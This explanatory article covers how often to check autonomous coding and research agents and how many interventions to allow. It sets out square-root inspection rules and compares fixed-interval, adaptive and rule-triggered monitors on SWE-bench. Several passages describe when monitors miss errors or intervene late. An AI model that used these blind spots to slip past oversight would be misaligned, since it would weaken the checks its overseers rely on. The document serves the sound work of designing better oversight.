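# Monitoring frequency and intervention budgets in the oversight of autonomous AI agents

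## What it means to supervise an agent, and what supervision costs

An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a large language model, that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. Supervising an agent means watching those steps during the run and intervening when the agent goes wrong. The overseer may be a person, a program of fixed rules or another language model; an automated overseer is called a monitor. Whoever deploys an agent must decide how closely the overseer watches and how freely it intervenes. Both decisions affect how often the agent succeeds, what a run costs and how much damage the agent does.

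*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, describes an agent's work as a loop in which the model plans, acts on its environment through a tool, observes the outcome and starts again. The software around the model, which the analysis calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back. An overseer can intervene through the harness, which can hold back an action until somebody approves it.

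### One run, step by step

*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents that repair faults in software projects, with and without monitors. The simpler one, mini-swe-agent, has only the command line as a tool and took 53 steps on average without a monitor. In each step, the agent writes out some reasoning, proposes a command, and gets back the output once the command has run. The record of all the steps is called the trajectory, and the model rereads the trajectory so far before every new step.

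Suppose the agent has just proposed its twentieth command. If no check is due, the command runs and the agent proposes the next one. If a check is due, the overseer receives the description of the fault, the recent part of the trajectory and the proposed command, and judges whether the run is on course. It may then do nothing or intervene, which means changing the run in any way, from a hint to a shutdown. The loop continues until the agent submits its repair or reaches the step limit, which was 150 in this experiment.

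One of Wang and colleagues' cases involved a bug in Django, a Python framework for building websites. Deleting a certain kind of database record was supposed to clear the record's identifying key, but did not. Django has a standard deletion route and a fast one, and these records take the fast one. The agent wrote its repair into the standard route and proposed to submit it. The monitor caught the mismatch before the submission went through, discarded the step and told the agent to work on the fast route. The second repair passed. Without a monitor, the agent submitted a repair that failed. A check one step later would have been too late, since the run would already have ended.

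The Django fault comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source projects. The agent must repair each fault so that the failing tests pass and the passing ones still do. The Lite version has 300 faults. GAIA consists of questions someone might ask a capable assistant, which take web searches, files and several tools to answer. HotPotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In ALFWorld, the agent uses text commands to do chores in a simulated household, such as putting a clean plate in the fridge. Researchers can score all four automatically, which makes oversight experiments easier to repeat but also biases the evidence towards tasks whose success a program can verify.

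### How often to look, how often to interfere, and what to do

Overseeing an agent involves three separate choices, which people often conflate when they talk about "more oversight". The first is the monitoring interval, the number of steps between two checks. The second is how many times the overseer may intervene, and a cap on that number is an intervention budget. The third is the form an intervention takes. The overseer can give advice by adding guidance to the agent's context while the proposed action goes ahead. It can replace the step, as the monitor did in the Django case, by discarding the action before it runs and having the agent produce another. It can also undo steps that have already run (a rollback), give the rest of the task to another model or a person (a handoff), or stop the run.

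An overseer can check an agent at every step and never interrupt it. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) presents LivePlan, a monitor that compares each action with fixed rules as it happens and calls a language model for advice only when a rule fires. When Wang and colleagues attached LivePlan to mini-swe-agent, 152 of 300 runs failed, and in 35 of those no rule fired, so LivePlan never intervened. In those 35 runs, the agent had picked the wrong piece of code to repair, or repaired it badly or only in part, and these mistakes don't show up as a suspicious pattern of actions. Checking more often would not have helped, because LivePlan was already checking every action.

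Other monitors intervene every time they check. Cadence, Wang and colleagues' own system, has only two possible verdicts, advice and step replacement, so even a healthy run receives guidance at every check. Its 5.9 checks per run on mini-swe-agent are therefore also 5.9 interventions. The simple fixed-interval monitor they used for comparison can only give advice, so it also intervenes at every check. If shortening such a monitor's interval changes the success rate, we can't tell from the result alone whether the cause was the extra checks or the extra interventions. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates checking from intervening in at least one situation. When its supervisor examines an agent that seems to be repeating itself, it can choose "approve", which lets a repetitive but productive process continue.

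### What supervision costs

The most visible cost of supervision is running the checks. A monitor built on a language model has to read the agent's trajectory, and providers charge for each token (a piece of text about as long as a short word) that the model reads or writes. With a check every three steps, Wang and colleagues' mini-swe-agent runs used 2.38 million tokens each, compared with 1.42 million without a monitor. The monitor's reading accounts for only part of the difference, because the supervised runs were also longer, at 69 steps instead of 53. They also succeeded more often. Fixed rules cost almost nothing to apply, which is why LivePlan and the supervisor from Lin and colleagues both run a cheap filter before the expensive model.

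When the overseer is a person, the scarce resource is time, but reviewers need to do more than glance at the end product. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, an account of OpenAI's internal figures, reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of human effort to correct. Reviewers also tire, so the tenth check of the day may be less effective than the first.

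Checks also lengthen the run if the agent waits for each result. Wink, a monitor that Wang and colleagues describe, avoids this delay by letting the agent continue while the monitor runs. The advice then arrives an unpredictable number of steps later, when the agent may have made the original mistake much worse. Whether the time saved is worth the risk of late correction depends on how quickly errors compound in the task.

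Intervention can also spoil a run that was going well, as when a monitor misreads a sound plan and talks the agent out of it. The disruption rate is the share of runs that would have succeeded without intervention but fail because of it. The recovery rate is the share that would have failed without intervention but succeed because of it.

Supervision costs also include the harm from errors that the overseer misses or catches late. In a sealed test environment, the worst outcome is usually a failed task. An agent with access to a company's systems can delete records or send a payment, and later checks can't reverse every such action. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the general point that agent failures carry distinctive risks because people have fewer opportunities to intervene. Unlike the other costs, this one falls as oversight increases, at least if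 the overseer has reasonably good judgement. It is also the hardest to quantify, and benchmark experiments mostly leave it out.

### When a check pays for itself

A supervised run can cost less than an unsupervised one. An agent in trouble may retry a failed repair or read page after page of irrelevant output until it hits its step limit. A check that gets the agent back on track, or ends a hopeless run, avoids the cost of those wasted steps.

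Late steps also use the most tokens. If each step adds *c* tokens to the trajectory and the model rereads all of it each time, a run of *n* steps reads roughly *cn*²/2 tokens, so token use grows with the square of the run's length. With Cadence attached, mini-swe-agent's average run fell from 53.2 steps to 46.4, a drop of 13%. The formula predicts a drop in tokens of about 24%, and the measured drop was 27%, including the monitor's own tokens. The agreement is rough, since averages hide widely varying run lengths, but it shows how a modest cut in steps can offset the tokens a monitor uses.

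Whether this happens depends on the agent. The table gives Wang and colleagues' results on SWE-bench Lite without a monitor and then with Cadence. The last column divides the tokens per run by the share of faults repaired.

| Agent and its language model | Steps per run | Tokens per run (millions) | Tokens per repaired fault (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.2 → 46.4 | 1.42 → 1.03 | 8.4 → 2.4 |
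| mini-swe-agent, Qwen3-Coder | 56.5 → 60.0 | 0.83 → 0.96 | 2.2 → 1.8 |
| Moatless, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.8 → 29.3 | 0.32 → 0.48 | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 22.9 → 26.6 | 0.35 → 0.46 | 0.7 → 0.9 |

Supervision lowered the cost per run only for the first agent, the one whose runs were both long and mostly unsuccessful. The next two agents cost more per run but less per repaired fault. GPT-5-mini, which already repaired nearly half the faults in short runs, cost more on both measures. This is what one would expect if supervision saves money by reducing wasted work, since an efficient agent wastes little.

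The saving in money is smaller than the saving in tokens, because the token counts add the agent's tokens to the monitor's, and the monitor ran on GPT-5.2, which costs several times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents also ran on models from 2025, which are far behind the strongest systems of late 2026. The last row suggests that better agents leave less to save on tasks of this size.

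Lin and colleagues found a saving on GAIA too. Their supervisor cut the average token use of a team of cooperating agents from 528,000 to 371,000 per question, while the overall success rate stayed at 50.91%. Success rose a little on the hardest questions and fell slightly on those of medium difficulty. Some of this saving may not come from rescuing runs in trouble, because the supervisor also shortens overlong web pages and tool outputs before the agents read them, which could be done without any oversight.

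### Three limits that share the word "budget"

An intervention budget caps how many times the overseer may change a run, while a token budget caps how much computation the run may use, whoever uses it. Liu and colleagues, for example, stopped each SWE-bench task at a cost of $2, and mini-swe-agent's 150-step limit sets a similar cap in steps rather than dollars. Either budget can run out while the other is nearly unused. An overseer with three interventions may use them all by step 15 of a run that has consumed few tokens, and then be unable to act on a correct alarm at step 45. A run may also use up its tokens before the overseer has intervened once.

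A tolerated false-alarm rate limits how often the overseer may raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, but it doesn't cap justified alarms. Its effect depends on the monitoring interval. Suppose each check on a healthy run has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others. With a check at every one of 50 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. With a check every five steps, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or just under 10%. A small error rate per check can therefore affect a large share of healthy runs. An intervention budget limits how many of those alarms lead to intervention, but it applies equally to false and true alarms.

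### Why the question has become more pressing

Agents now take on much longer jobs than they did even a year ago. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tracks this with a measure called the time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an agent is expected to succeed half the time. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long agents work on them.

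*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the series as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last figure has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The test had too few hard tasks with well-measured completion times. In January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

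METR's next update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), appeared on 20 November. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand and deserve some caution. Models did worse on the update's tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff thought none of the evaluations that AI models designed for them were useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

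Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what agents manage on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) supports him with company data. In October, OpenAI's agents working unaided had a success rate of 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Both rates had roughly doubled or better since March. Even if Naam is right, the need for oversight is no smaller, because his argument implies that people already give agents hours of work at a time and that more than half of those jobs fail without help.

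The volume of that work is outgrowing people's capacity to watch it. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that by mid-October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once, and over a tenth ran at least sixteen. It puts the agents' daily work at 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day supervising would have about ten minutes for each hour of agent work.

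## How often to check at a fixed interval

The simplest schedule checks the agent every *k* steps, whatever the agent is doing. Shortening the interval catches errors sooner but requires more checks. The best interval depends on three numbers: the resources each check uses (*c*), the number of new errors per step (*r*), and the harm an undetected error does in each further step (*h*). Resources and harm must be measured in the same unit, such as dollars, minutes or tokens.

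### The square-root rule

With a check every *k* steps, checking costs *c*/*k* per step. An error is equally likely to start anywhere between two checks, so it lasts for half an interval on average before the next check finds it. *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, a book on the upkeep of equipment, uses the same average for machine faults. Each error therefore costs about *h* × *k*/2, and the total is

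cost per step = *c*/*k* + *r* × *h* × *k*/2.

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

*k* = √(2*c*/(*r* × *h*)).

Suppose a check costs 1 unit, the agent makes an error every 50 steps on average (*r* = 0.02), and an undetected error costs 4 units per step. The best interval is then √(2/0.08), or 5 steps.

| Steps between checks | Cost of checks per step | Cost of errors per step | Total |
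|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

The total changes slowly near its minimum. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the total by only 25%. Because the formula takes a square root, an estimate of *r* that is four times too high only halves the interval. This tolerance matters because nobody knows *r* or *h* precisely for a new agent on a new task.

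Some oversight work has no effect on the best interval. If correcting an error takes ten minutes no matter when the overseer finds it, corrections add the same amount of time at every interval. Reading also adds the same amount at every interval if the monitor reads each step only once. *c* should therefore include only the parts of a check that don't depend on the number of new steps, such as rereading the task description and writing a verdict.

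### Its origins in inspection and checkpointing

The rule is much older than AI agents. Inspection theory deals with systems whose failures show up only when somebody checks, such as an idle standby generator. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out optimal inspection schedules in 1963, and *An Inspection Policy Model for Production Facilities* calls their work the classical treatment. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* minimises the same sum as above, the cost of checking plus the expected loss from undetected failure. It gives an explicit solution when the loss is proportional to how long the failure lasts, as a constant *h* assumes.

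The same square root applies to how often a long computation should save its state. After a crash, the computation restarts from its last saved state, called a checkpoint, or from the beginning if there is none. Saving more often reduces the work lost in a crash, but each save takes time. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) approximates the best interval between checkpoints as √(2 × saving time × mean time between failures). This is the rule above with *r* equal to one over the mean time between failures and *h* equal to 1, since each minute of lost work takes a minute to redo.

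Young applied his formula to an IBM 360/50 that suffered 19.5 errors a week. The machine ran two jobs at once for 144 hours a week, so each job went almost 15 hours between failures on average. Saving a checkpoint took 15 seconds, and the best interval between checkpoints was about 21 minutes. According to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024), researchers and practitioners have used Young's interval ever since.

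*A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (Daly, 2006) pairs the simple approximation with a second formula for machines that fail almost as fast as they can save a checkpoint. The resulting interval can be wrong by about a third, but the error adds at most about 4% to the total running time.

Operators notice a computer crash at once and lose only the work since the last save, but an agent's error can go unnoticed until the next check. That check may show only that something went wrong in the last *k* steps. If the operators then roll back to the last good state, the agent has to redo all *k* steps, rather than the half that a crash would lose on average. The factor of 2 therefore disappears, and the best interval is close to √(*c*/*r*) when *c* is small and errors are rare, with *c* measured in steps of the agent's work.

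Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived this version and tested it on GPT-6 Astra. The task was a chain of 16 calculations, each using the previous result, with numbers of up to 16 digits. The model got about 4.9% of steps wrong, and without checks it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. The researchers counted each check as 1, 4 or 16 model calls and used earlier data to predict which interval would need the fewest calls in total. The predictions were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and all three matched the measurements. The last match is weaker evidence, because the formula's totals for 8 and 16 steps are within half a percent of each other.

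In this test, a program checked each segment without error, and few overseers of real agents have a checker that reliable. Zhao and colleagues also found that the best interval shrinks to a single step if the resources a check uses are strictly proportional to the segment's length. In that case, longer intervals don't reduce the total resources spent on checking, and they leave more work to redo.

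### Checks that miss errors or raise false alarms

Suppose each check catches an existing error with probability *q*. The overseer then needs 1/*q* checks on average to find it. The first comes after half an interval and each later one adds a full interval, so the average delay grows from *k*/2 to *k*(1/*q* − 1/2). The best interval becomes

*k* = √(*c* / (*r* × *h* × (1/*q* − 1/2))).

In the worked example, a monitor that catches half the errors should check about every 3 steps instead of every 5. The lowest achievable cost rises from 0.40 to 0.69 per step, so checking more often only partly makes up for the errors the monitor misses.

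This calculation assumes that a monitor that misses an error has an independent chance of catching it at the next check. That is doubtful for language models, which may misread the same flawed plan in the same way every time. If the monitor instead always catches half the errors at the first check and never catches the rest, checking helps only with the half it can catch, so *r* effectively drops to 0.01 and the best interval rises to about 7 steps. With a 50% catch rate, the best interval can therefore be 3 or 7 steps, depending on whether the monitor keeps missing the same errors. One could test this by having a monitor inspect the same known error at several points in a run and seeing whether its later verdicts differ from its first.

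False alarms raise the cost of a check from *c* to *c* + *a* × *f*, where *a* is the probability that a check on a healthy run gives a false alarm and *f* is the cost of each false alarm. With a 5% false-alarm rate and a cost of 20 units per false alarm, the cost of a check in the example doubles from 1 to 2, and the best interval rises from 5 steps to about 7.

Deeb and Hryniewicz (2004), in *An approximate optimal economic inspection interval*, included both false alarms and misses in a model of factory inspection. For long production runs with rare false alarms, their formula reduces to the one here. In their exact calculations for one set of cases with long runs, where a check cost a tenth as much as investigating a false alarm, raising the false-alarm rate from 1% to 5% lengthened the best interval by 17%. Raising the miss rate from 1% to 10% shortened it by 8%. The simple formula predicts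 almost the same changes.

An imperfect check may also not be worth making at all. *A Criterion for the Economic Application of Imperfect Inspections* addresses this question using the chance of detection and the penalty costs. The answer also depends on the length of the run. One reliable check halfway through a run of *n* steps avoids about *r* × *h* × *n*²/4 in expected harm. With the numbers from the worked example, that covers the cost of the check only if the run is longer than 7 steps.

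### Where the rule fails

The assumption that catching a problem early limits the damage fails for irreversible harm, such as deleted records. The loss is the same at every interval, so it doesn't affect the choice of interval, however large it is. A monitor that inspects proposed actions before they run can prevent such harm, but if it checks only every *k* steps, it stops only one harmful action in *k*. Both its benefit and the resources it uses are then proportional to 1/*k*, so it is worth checking either every step or none. The sensible remedy is to require approval for every dangerous action.

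Errors also cluster, whereas the rule treats them as independent events occurring at a constant rate. Daly notes that equal spacing is optimal under that assumption. Young adopted it for convenience but admitted that real failures bunch together, because "you think you have the cause of the failure fixed, but you don't". A coding agent that has misunderstood a fault similarly tends to fail again after an attempted fix. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra's error rate varied sharply between points in the chain, even though every step was the same type of calculation.

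To estimate the cost of ignoring such variation, suppose half of an agent's runs have an error rate of 0.08 per step and the other half 0.005, with *c* and *h* as before. The best intervals are 2.5 steps for the high-error runs and 10 for the low-error runs, at an average cost of 0.50 per step. A single interval based on the average error rate would be 3.4 steps and cost 0.58 per step. An overseer who could tell the two kinds of run apart would save about 14%, minus the cost of telling them apart.

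Losses can also grow faster than linearly, for instance when later work builds on a wrong assumption and all of it needs replacing. If the loss from an error grows with the square of its duration, the best interval follows a cube root instead of a square root. With a loss of 0.8 units times the square of the duration, an error lasting 5 steps does the same harm as in the original example, and the best interval falls only slightly, from 5 steps to about 4.5. But at an interval of 15 steps, the total loss from checks and errors is nearly four times the minimum, compared with 1.7 times in the linear case. Shorter intervals are therefore safer when errors may compound.

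Finally, the rule assumes that errors are rare within an interval. In Daly's simulations, where each save took five minutes, the simple model predicted running times well with one failure a day. It became less accurate at one failure every six hours and failed entirely at one every 15 minutes. For an agent that errs every few steps, the formula tends to overstate the harm from a long interval, because a second mistake usually adds less harm to a run that already contains one.

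### Experiments with different intervals

Few researchers have varied the interval while holding everything else constant. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model for human overseers along the lines above. In the model, the user confirms the work so far, finds any error, corrects it and has the agent redo what followed. Forty-eight people then supervised agents on tasks in three domains. Tasks took 13.54% less time with the model's intermediate checks than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks. Because the study compared the model's checks only with a single check at the end, it provides good evidence for checking during the run but little evidence about whether the model picked the best interval.

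*Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) compared a language-model verifier that ran every five steps with one that ran only at the end. On OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, the agent's success rate was 21.7% without a verifier, 23.4% with a check at the end and 24.3% with periodic checks. On VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks, the rates were 45.0%, 46.1% and 46.9%. Periodic checks outperformed final checks by less than one percentage point on both sets, a difference too small to be strong evidence that they work better.

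In a preliminary study for Cadence, Wang and colleagues tried more intervals. They first ran mini-swe-agent with GPT-5-mini once, without a monitor, on the 300 faults of SWE-bench Lite, and sorted the faults into the 145 it repaired and the 155 it didn't. They then reran all 300 with a GPT-5.2 monitor that gave advice every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps.

For faults that the agent had failed to repair, success fell from 23.87% with a check every 3 steps to 14.19% with a check every 15. For faults it had repaired, success was at least 88.28% at every interval. Token use per run fell as checks became less frequent, from 0.45 to 0.30 million for the repaired faults and from 0.70 to 0.49 million for the others. Wang and colleagues concluded that runs that are going badly need closer supervision than runs that are going well, which is why Cadence adjusts its interval during the run.

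The way Wang and colleagues formed the groups complicates this reading. An agent's result on a given fault varies between runs, so one earlier run sorts the faults partly by luck. Suppose the unmonitored agent had a 50% chance of success on 60 of the 300 faults and always got the same result on the rest. About 30 of those 60 would land in each group. In a second run without a monitor, the agent would succeed on about 15 faults it had previously failed and fail on about 15 it had previously solved. The success rates would be about 9.7% for the earlier failures and 89.7% for the earlier successes, not far from what the study found with sparse checks. Rerunning the agent without a monitor as a control would show how much of the result is luck, but Wang and colleagues report no such control. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero where the model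 allowed it. This reduces the variation but doesn't remove it.

Part of the result holds despite the sorting problem. If the monitor had no effect, about as many faults should switch from failure to success as from success to failure. With a check every 15 steps, 22 faults switched to success and at most 17 to failure, a gap that chance could easily produce. With a check every 3 steps, 37 switched to success and again at most 17 to failure, which is hard to attribute to chance. The comparison between intervals also avoids the sorting problem, since all four used the same groups. But the drop from 23.87% to 14.19% amounts to only 15 faults. That is about two standard errors if the runs are independent, so the decline is probably real but its size is uncertain.

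The main experiment avoids the sorting problem by comparing results on all 300 faults. Both agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is weaker than GPT-5-mini on this benchmark, and the monitor again gave only advice.

| Agent | Steps between checks | Faults repaired | Checks per run | Steps per run | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | no monitor | 17.00% | – | 53.2 | 1.42 |
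| mini-swe-agent | 3 | 33.33% | 20.8 | 68.9 | 2.38 |
| mini-swe-agent | 5 | 34.00% | 10.1 | 58.2 | 1.75 |
| mini-swe-agent | 7 | 26.33% | 6.0 | 50.8 | 1.33 |
| Moatless | no monitor | 24.00% | – | 24.8 | 0.32 |
| Moatless | 3 | 33.00% | 9.1 | 29.2 | 0.48 |
| Moatless | 5 | 30.67% | 4.6 | 26.4 | 0.39 |
| Moatless | 7 | 31.00% | 3.5 | 28.1 | 0.42 |

Every interval did better than no monitor. For mini-swe-agent, checking every 3 steps was worse than checking every 5, since it used far more tokens and repaired two fewer faults. Checking every 7 steps used fewer tokens than no monitor (1.33 million against 1.42 million) because the runs became shorter, but it repaired 23 fewer faults than checking every 5. Each of those 23 extra repairs took about 5.5 million tokens, so the choice between 5 and 7 depends on whether a repair is worth that many tokens.

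The number of faults repaired with Moatless varied by at most seven across the three intervals, with no clear pattern. This could be noise or the flat minimum that the rule predicts. Checking every 3 steps instead of every 5 led to seven more repairs at roughly 4 million tokens each, three times the average for a repair. A step is also a larger unit of work for Moatless, which can make several tool calls in one. Wang and colleagues studied 284 failed runs with Cadence and found that 23 had ended before the first check, all of them with Moatless. An interval that suits one agent may therefore be too long for another, and they suggest counting tool calls as well as steps.

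The decline at 7 steps appeared again when Wang and colleagues let the fixed-interval monitor discard bad steps as well as give advice. Mini-swe-agent then repaired 45.67% of faults with a check every 3 steps, 42.00% with a check every 5, and 33.33% with a check every 7. At all three intervals, it used fewer tokens than the unmonitored agent. This monitor also did better than the advice-only monitor at every interval. With a check every 7 steps, it roughly matched the advice-only monitor's best result using a little over half the tokens.

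## Schedules and triggers that adapt to the agent

A fixed interval gives a run that is going well as many checks as one that is going badly. An overseer can instead time each check according to how the run is going. Cadence adjusts the interval after every check, while other monitors wait for a warning sign, which may come from fixed rules, a forecast or the agent.

### How Cadence sets its interval

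Cadence first checks the agent at step 5. If the run is on course or shows only minor lapses, the monitor gives advice and lengthens the interval by 2 steps, up to a maximum of 20. If the agent is stuck, is repeating a failed approach or is about to make things worse, the monitor replaces the proposed step and resets the interval to 5. A run of 46 steps might go like this:

| Check at step | Verdict | Steps until the next check |
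|---|---|---|
| 5 | advice | 7 |
| 12 | advice | 9 |
| 21 | step replacement | 5 |
| 26 | advice | 7 |
| 33 | advice | 9 |
| 42 | advice | 11 |

The agent submits its repair at step 46, before the check due at step 53. By then it has been checked six times, compared with nine under a fixed interval of 5. If every verdict is advice, the checks fall at steps 5, 12, 21, 32, 45, 60, 77 and 96, and the interval reaches its maximum of 20 only after that. Few runs last that long, and Wang and colleagues report that only 1.7% of checks reached the maximum.

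The schedule relaxes slowly but tightens immediately. Wang and colleagues cite a 1988 paper by Jacobson on internet congestion control, in which a computer raises its sending rate gradually and cuts it sharply when the network shows signs of overload. The same approach makes sense for oversight if missing an error is worse than making an unnecessary check.

The schedule's weakness is its dependence on the monitor's own verdicts. If the monitor mistakes a failing run for a healthy one, it lengthens the interval before the next check, which gives the error more time to grow. Even a perfect monitor can't detect a failure until its next check. If the agent in the table had gone wrong at step 43 and kept working, the monitor would have detected it ten steps later.

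### What the schedule adds

Wang and colleagues compared Cadence with LivePlan and with a monitor that uses LivePlan's rules but answers each one with a stock message instead of calling a language model. Both agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Cadence and LivePlan used GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Monitor | Faults repaired | Monitor's model calls per run | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
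| mini-swe-agent | none | 17.00% | – | 1.42 |
| mini-swe-agent | rules with stock advice | 24.00% | – | 1.37 |
| mini-swe-agent | LivePlan | 26.67% | 2.2 | 1.47 |
| mini-swe-agent | Cadence | 42.33% | 5.9 | 1.03 |
| Moatless | none | 24.00% | – | 0.32 |
| Moatless | rules with stock advice | 25.67% | – | 0.46 |
| Moatless | LivePlan | 35.33% | 2.2 | 0.51 |
| Moatless | Cadence | 39.67% | 4.0 | 0.48 |

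Cadence's lead over the other monitors, including the fixed-interval ones that only give advice, was statistically significant in every case except LivePlan on Moatless (p = 0.12 after correction for multiple comparisons).

These results reflect both the schedule and the interventions. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues kept both types of intervention but replaced the schedule with fixed intervals. They also tried other starting intervals and growth steps. All eight versions ran on mini-swe-agent.

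| Schedule | Faults repaired | Checks per run | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| start at 5, grow by 2 (standard) | 42.33% | 5.9 | 1.03 |
| start at 5, grow by 4 | 37.00% | 5.5 | 1.12 |
| start at 5, grow by 6 | 34.00% | 4.4 | 0.96 |
| start at 3, grow by 2 | 41.00% | 9.1 | 1.32 |
| start at 7, grow by 2 | 36.00% | 4.6 | 1.12 |
| fixed at 3 | 45.67% | 12.5 | 1.18 |
| fixed at 5 | 42.00% | 8.0 | 1.20 |
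| fixed at 7 | 33.33% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Checking every 3 steps repaired ten more faults than the standard schedule (not statistically significant, p = 0.24) and used 15% more tokens. Each extra repair took about 4.6 million tokens, roughly twice Cadence's average. Checking every 5 steps repaired one fault fewer than the standard schedule and used 17% more tokens. The standard schedule therefore mainly saves tokens. Cadence succeeds more often than the fixed-interval monitor that only gives advice, mostly because Cadence can discard steps.

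Wang and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion from the last row that well-timed checks are crucial. A fixed interval of 7 repaired 9 percentage points fewer faults than the standard schedule, though it used as many tokens and nearly as many checks. Results from the other adaptive schedules make this conclusion doubtful. Three of them averaged between 4.4 and 5.5 checks per run, about the same as the fixed interval of 7, and repaired 34% to 37% of faults, which is 1 to 4 points more than the fixed interval did. That difference could be due to chance.

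Cadence's settings matter about as much as the choice between a fixed and an adaptive schedule. With a growth step of 6, the checks in a healthy run fall at steps 5, 16, 33 and 53, so a mistake at step 17 goes unnoticed for 16 steps. Success dropped from 42.33% to 34.00%. This was no better than the fixed-interval monitor that only gives advice every 5 steps, though it used 45% fewer tokens. The standard settings did best of the five adaptive versions, but part of their lead may be luck because all five ran on the same 300 faults. Cadence will probably need retuning for other agents.

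### Rules that decide when to call a model

LivePlan, the monitor from *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, calls a language model only when one of its fixed rules fires. Checking the rules takes a few milliseconds and relies on two summaries of the agent's trajectory. One is a graph whose points are the agent's actions and thoughts, linked in the order they occurred. A link back to an earlier point means the agent is repeating itself, and repeated loops mean it is going over the same steps without making progress. The other summary lists the phase of work each step belongs to, such as finding the fault, reproducing it, writing a repair or testing it. This list shows when a phase is missing, for example when the agent is about to submit a repair it hasn't tested.

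LivePlan counts seven consecutive steps in one phase as stagnation. Liu and colleagues took this threshold from unmonitored runs, in which the longest stretch in a single phase averaged 5.64 steps when the agent succeeded and 7.61 when it failed. These averages are close, so the rule probably fires in many successful runs too. LivePlan therefore responds to stagnation only with advice, and blocks actions only for circular behaviour and skipped phases, subject to caps on how often it may intervene.

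Liu and colleagues separate detecting trouble from giving advice because they think a model asked for corrections will tend to find something to correct. They also argue that periodic checks can bring advice too late. In their example, an adviser reviewed a DeepSeek-V3 agent every five steps. At step 10, the agent was viewing the faulty code, but the adviser concluded that it had not found the fault and told it to keep exploring. By step 15, when the adviser suggested a repair, the agent had already decided to finish. However, the check at step 10 came at the right time, and the useful advice was late only because the adviser had misjudged the agent's progress.

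They compared LivePlan with such a five-step adviser on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software faults designed so that models are unlikely to have seen the solutions in training. Both monitors oversaw SWE-agent and used the same advising model.

| Agent's language model | Monitor | Tasks solved | Cost per task | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | none | 21.76% | $0.05 | – |
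| DeepSeek-V3 | adviser every 5 steps | 28.79% | $0.12 | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | LivePlan | 34.09% | $0.15 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 13.17% | $0.78 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | adviser every 5 steps | 26.14% | $0.84 | 7.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | LivePlan | 28.41% | $1.04 | 3.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | none | 52.50% | $0.24 | – |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | adviser every 5 steps | 54.54% | $0.32 | 7.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | LivePlan | 57.95% | $0.24 | 1.5 |

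LivePlan solved more tasks than the five-step adviser, with fewer interventions, for all three models. Its lead was about 14, 6 and 9 tasks out of some 264. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on only the tasks where two unmonitored runs had given the same result, which removes those whose outcome depends most on luck. The lead then fell to 7, 1 and 5 tasks. LivePlan led in every comparison, but these results are weak evidence that rule-based triggers beat a fixed interval. The evidence that LivePlan beats having no monitor is much stronger. LivePlan also raised success by 5 to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified, an easier set of 500 faults.

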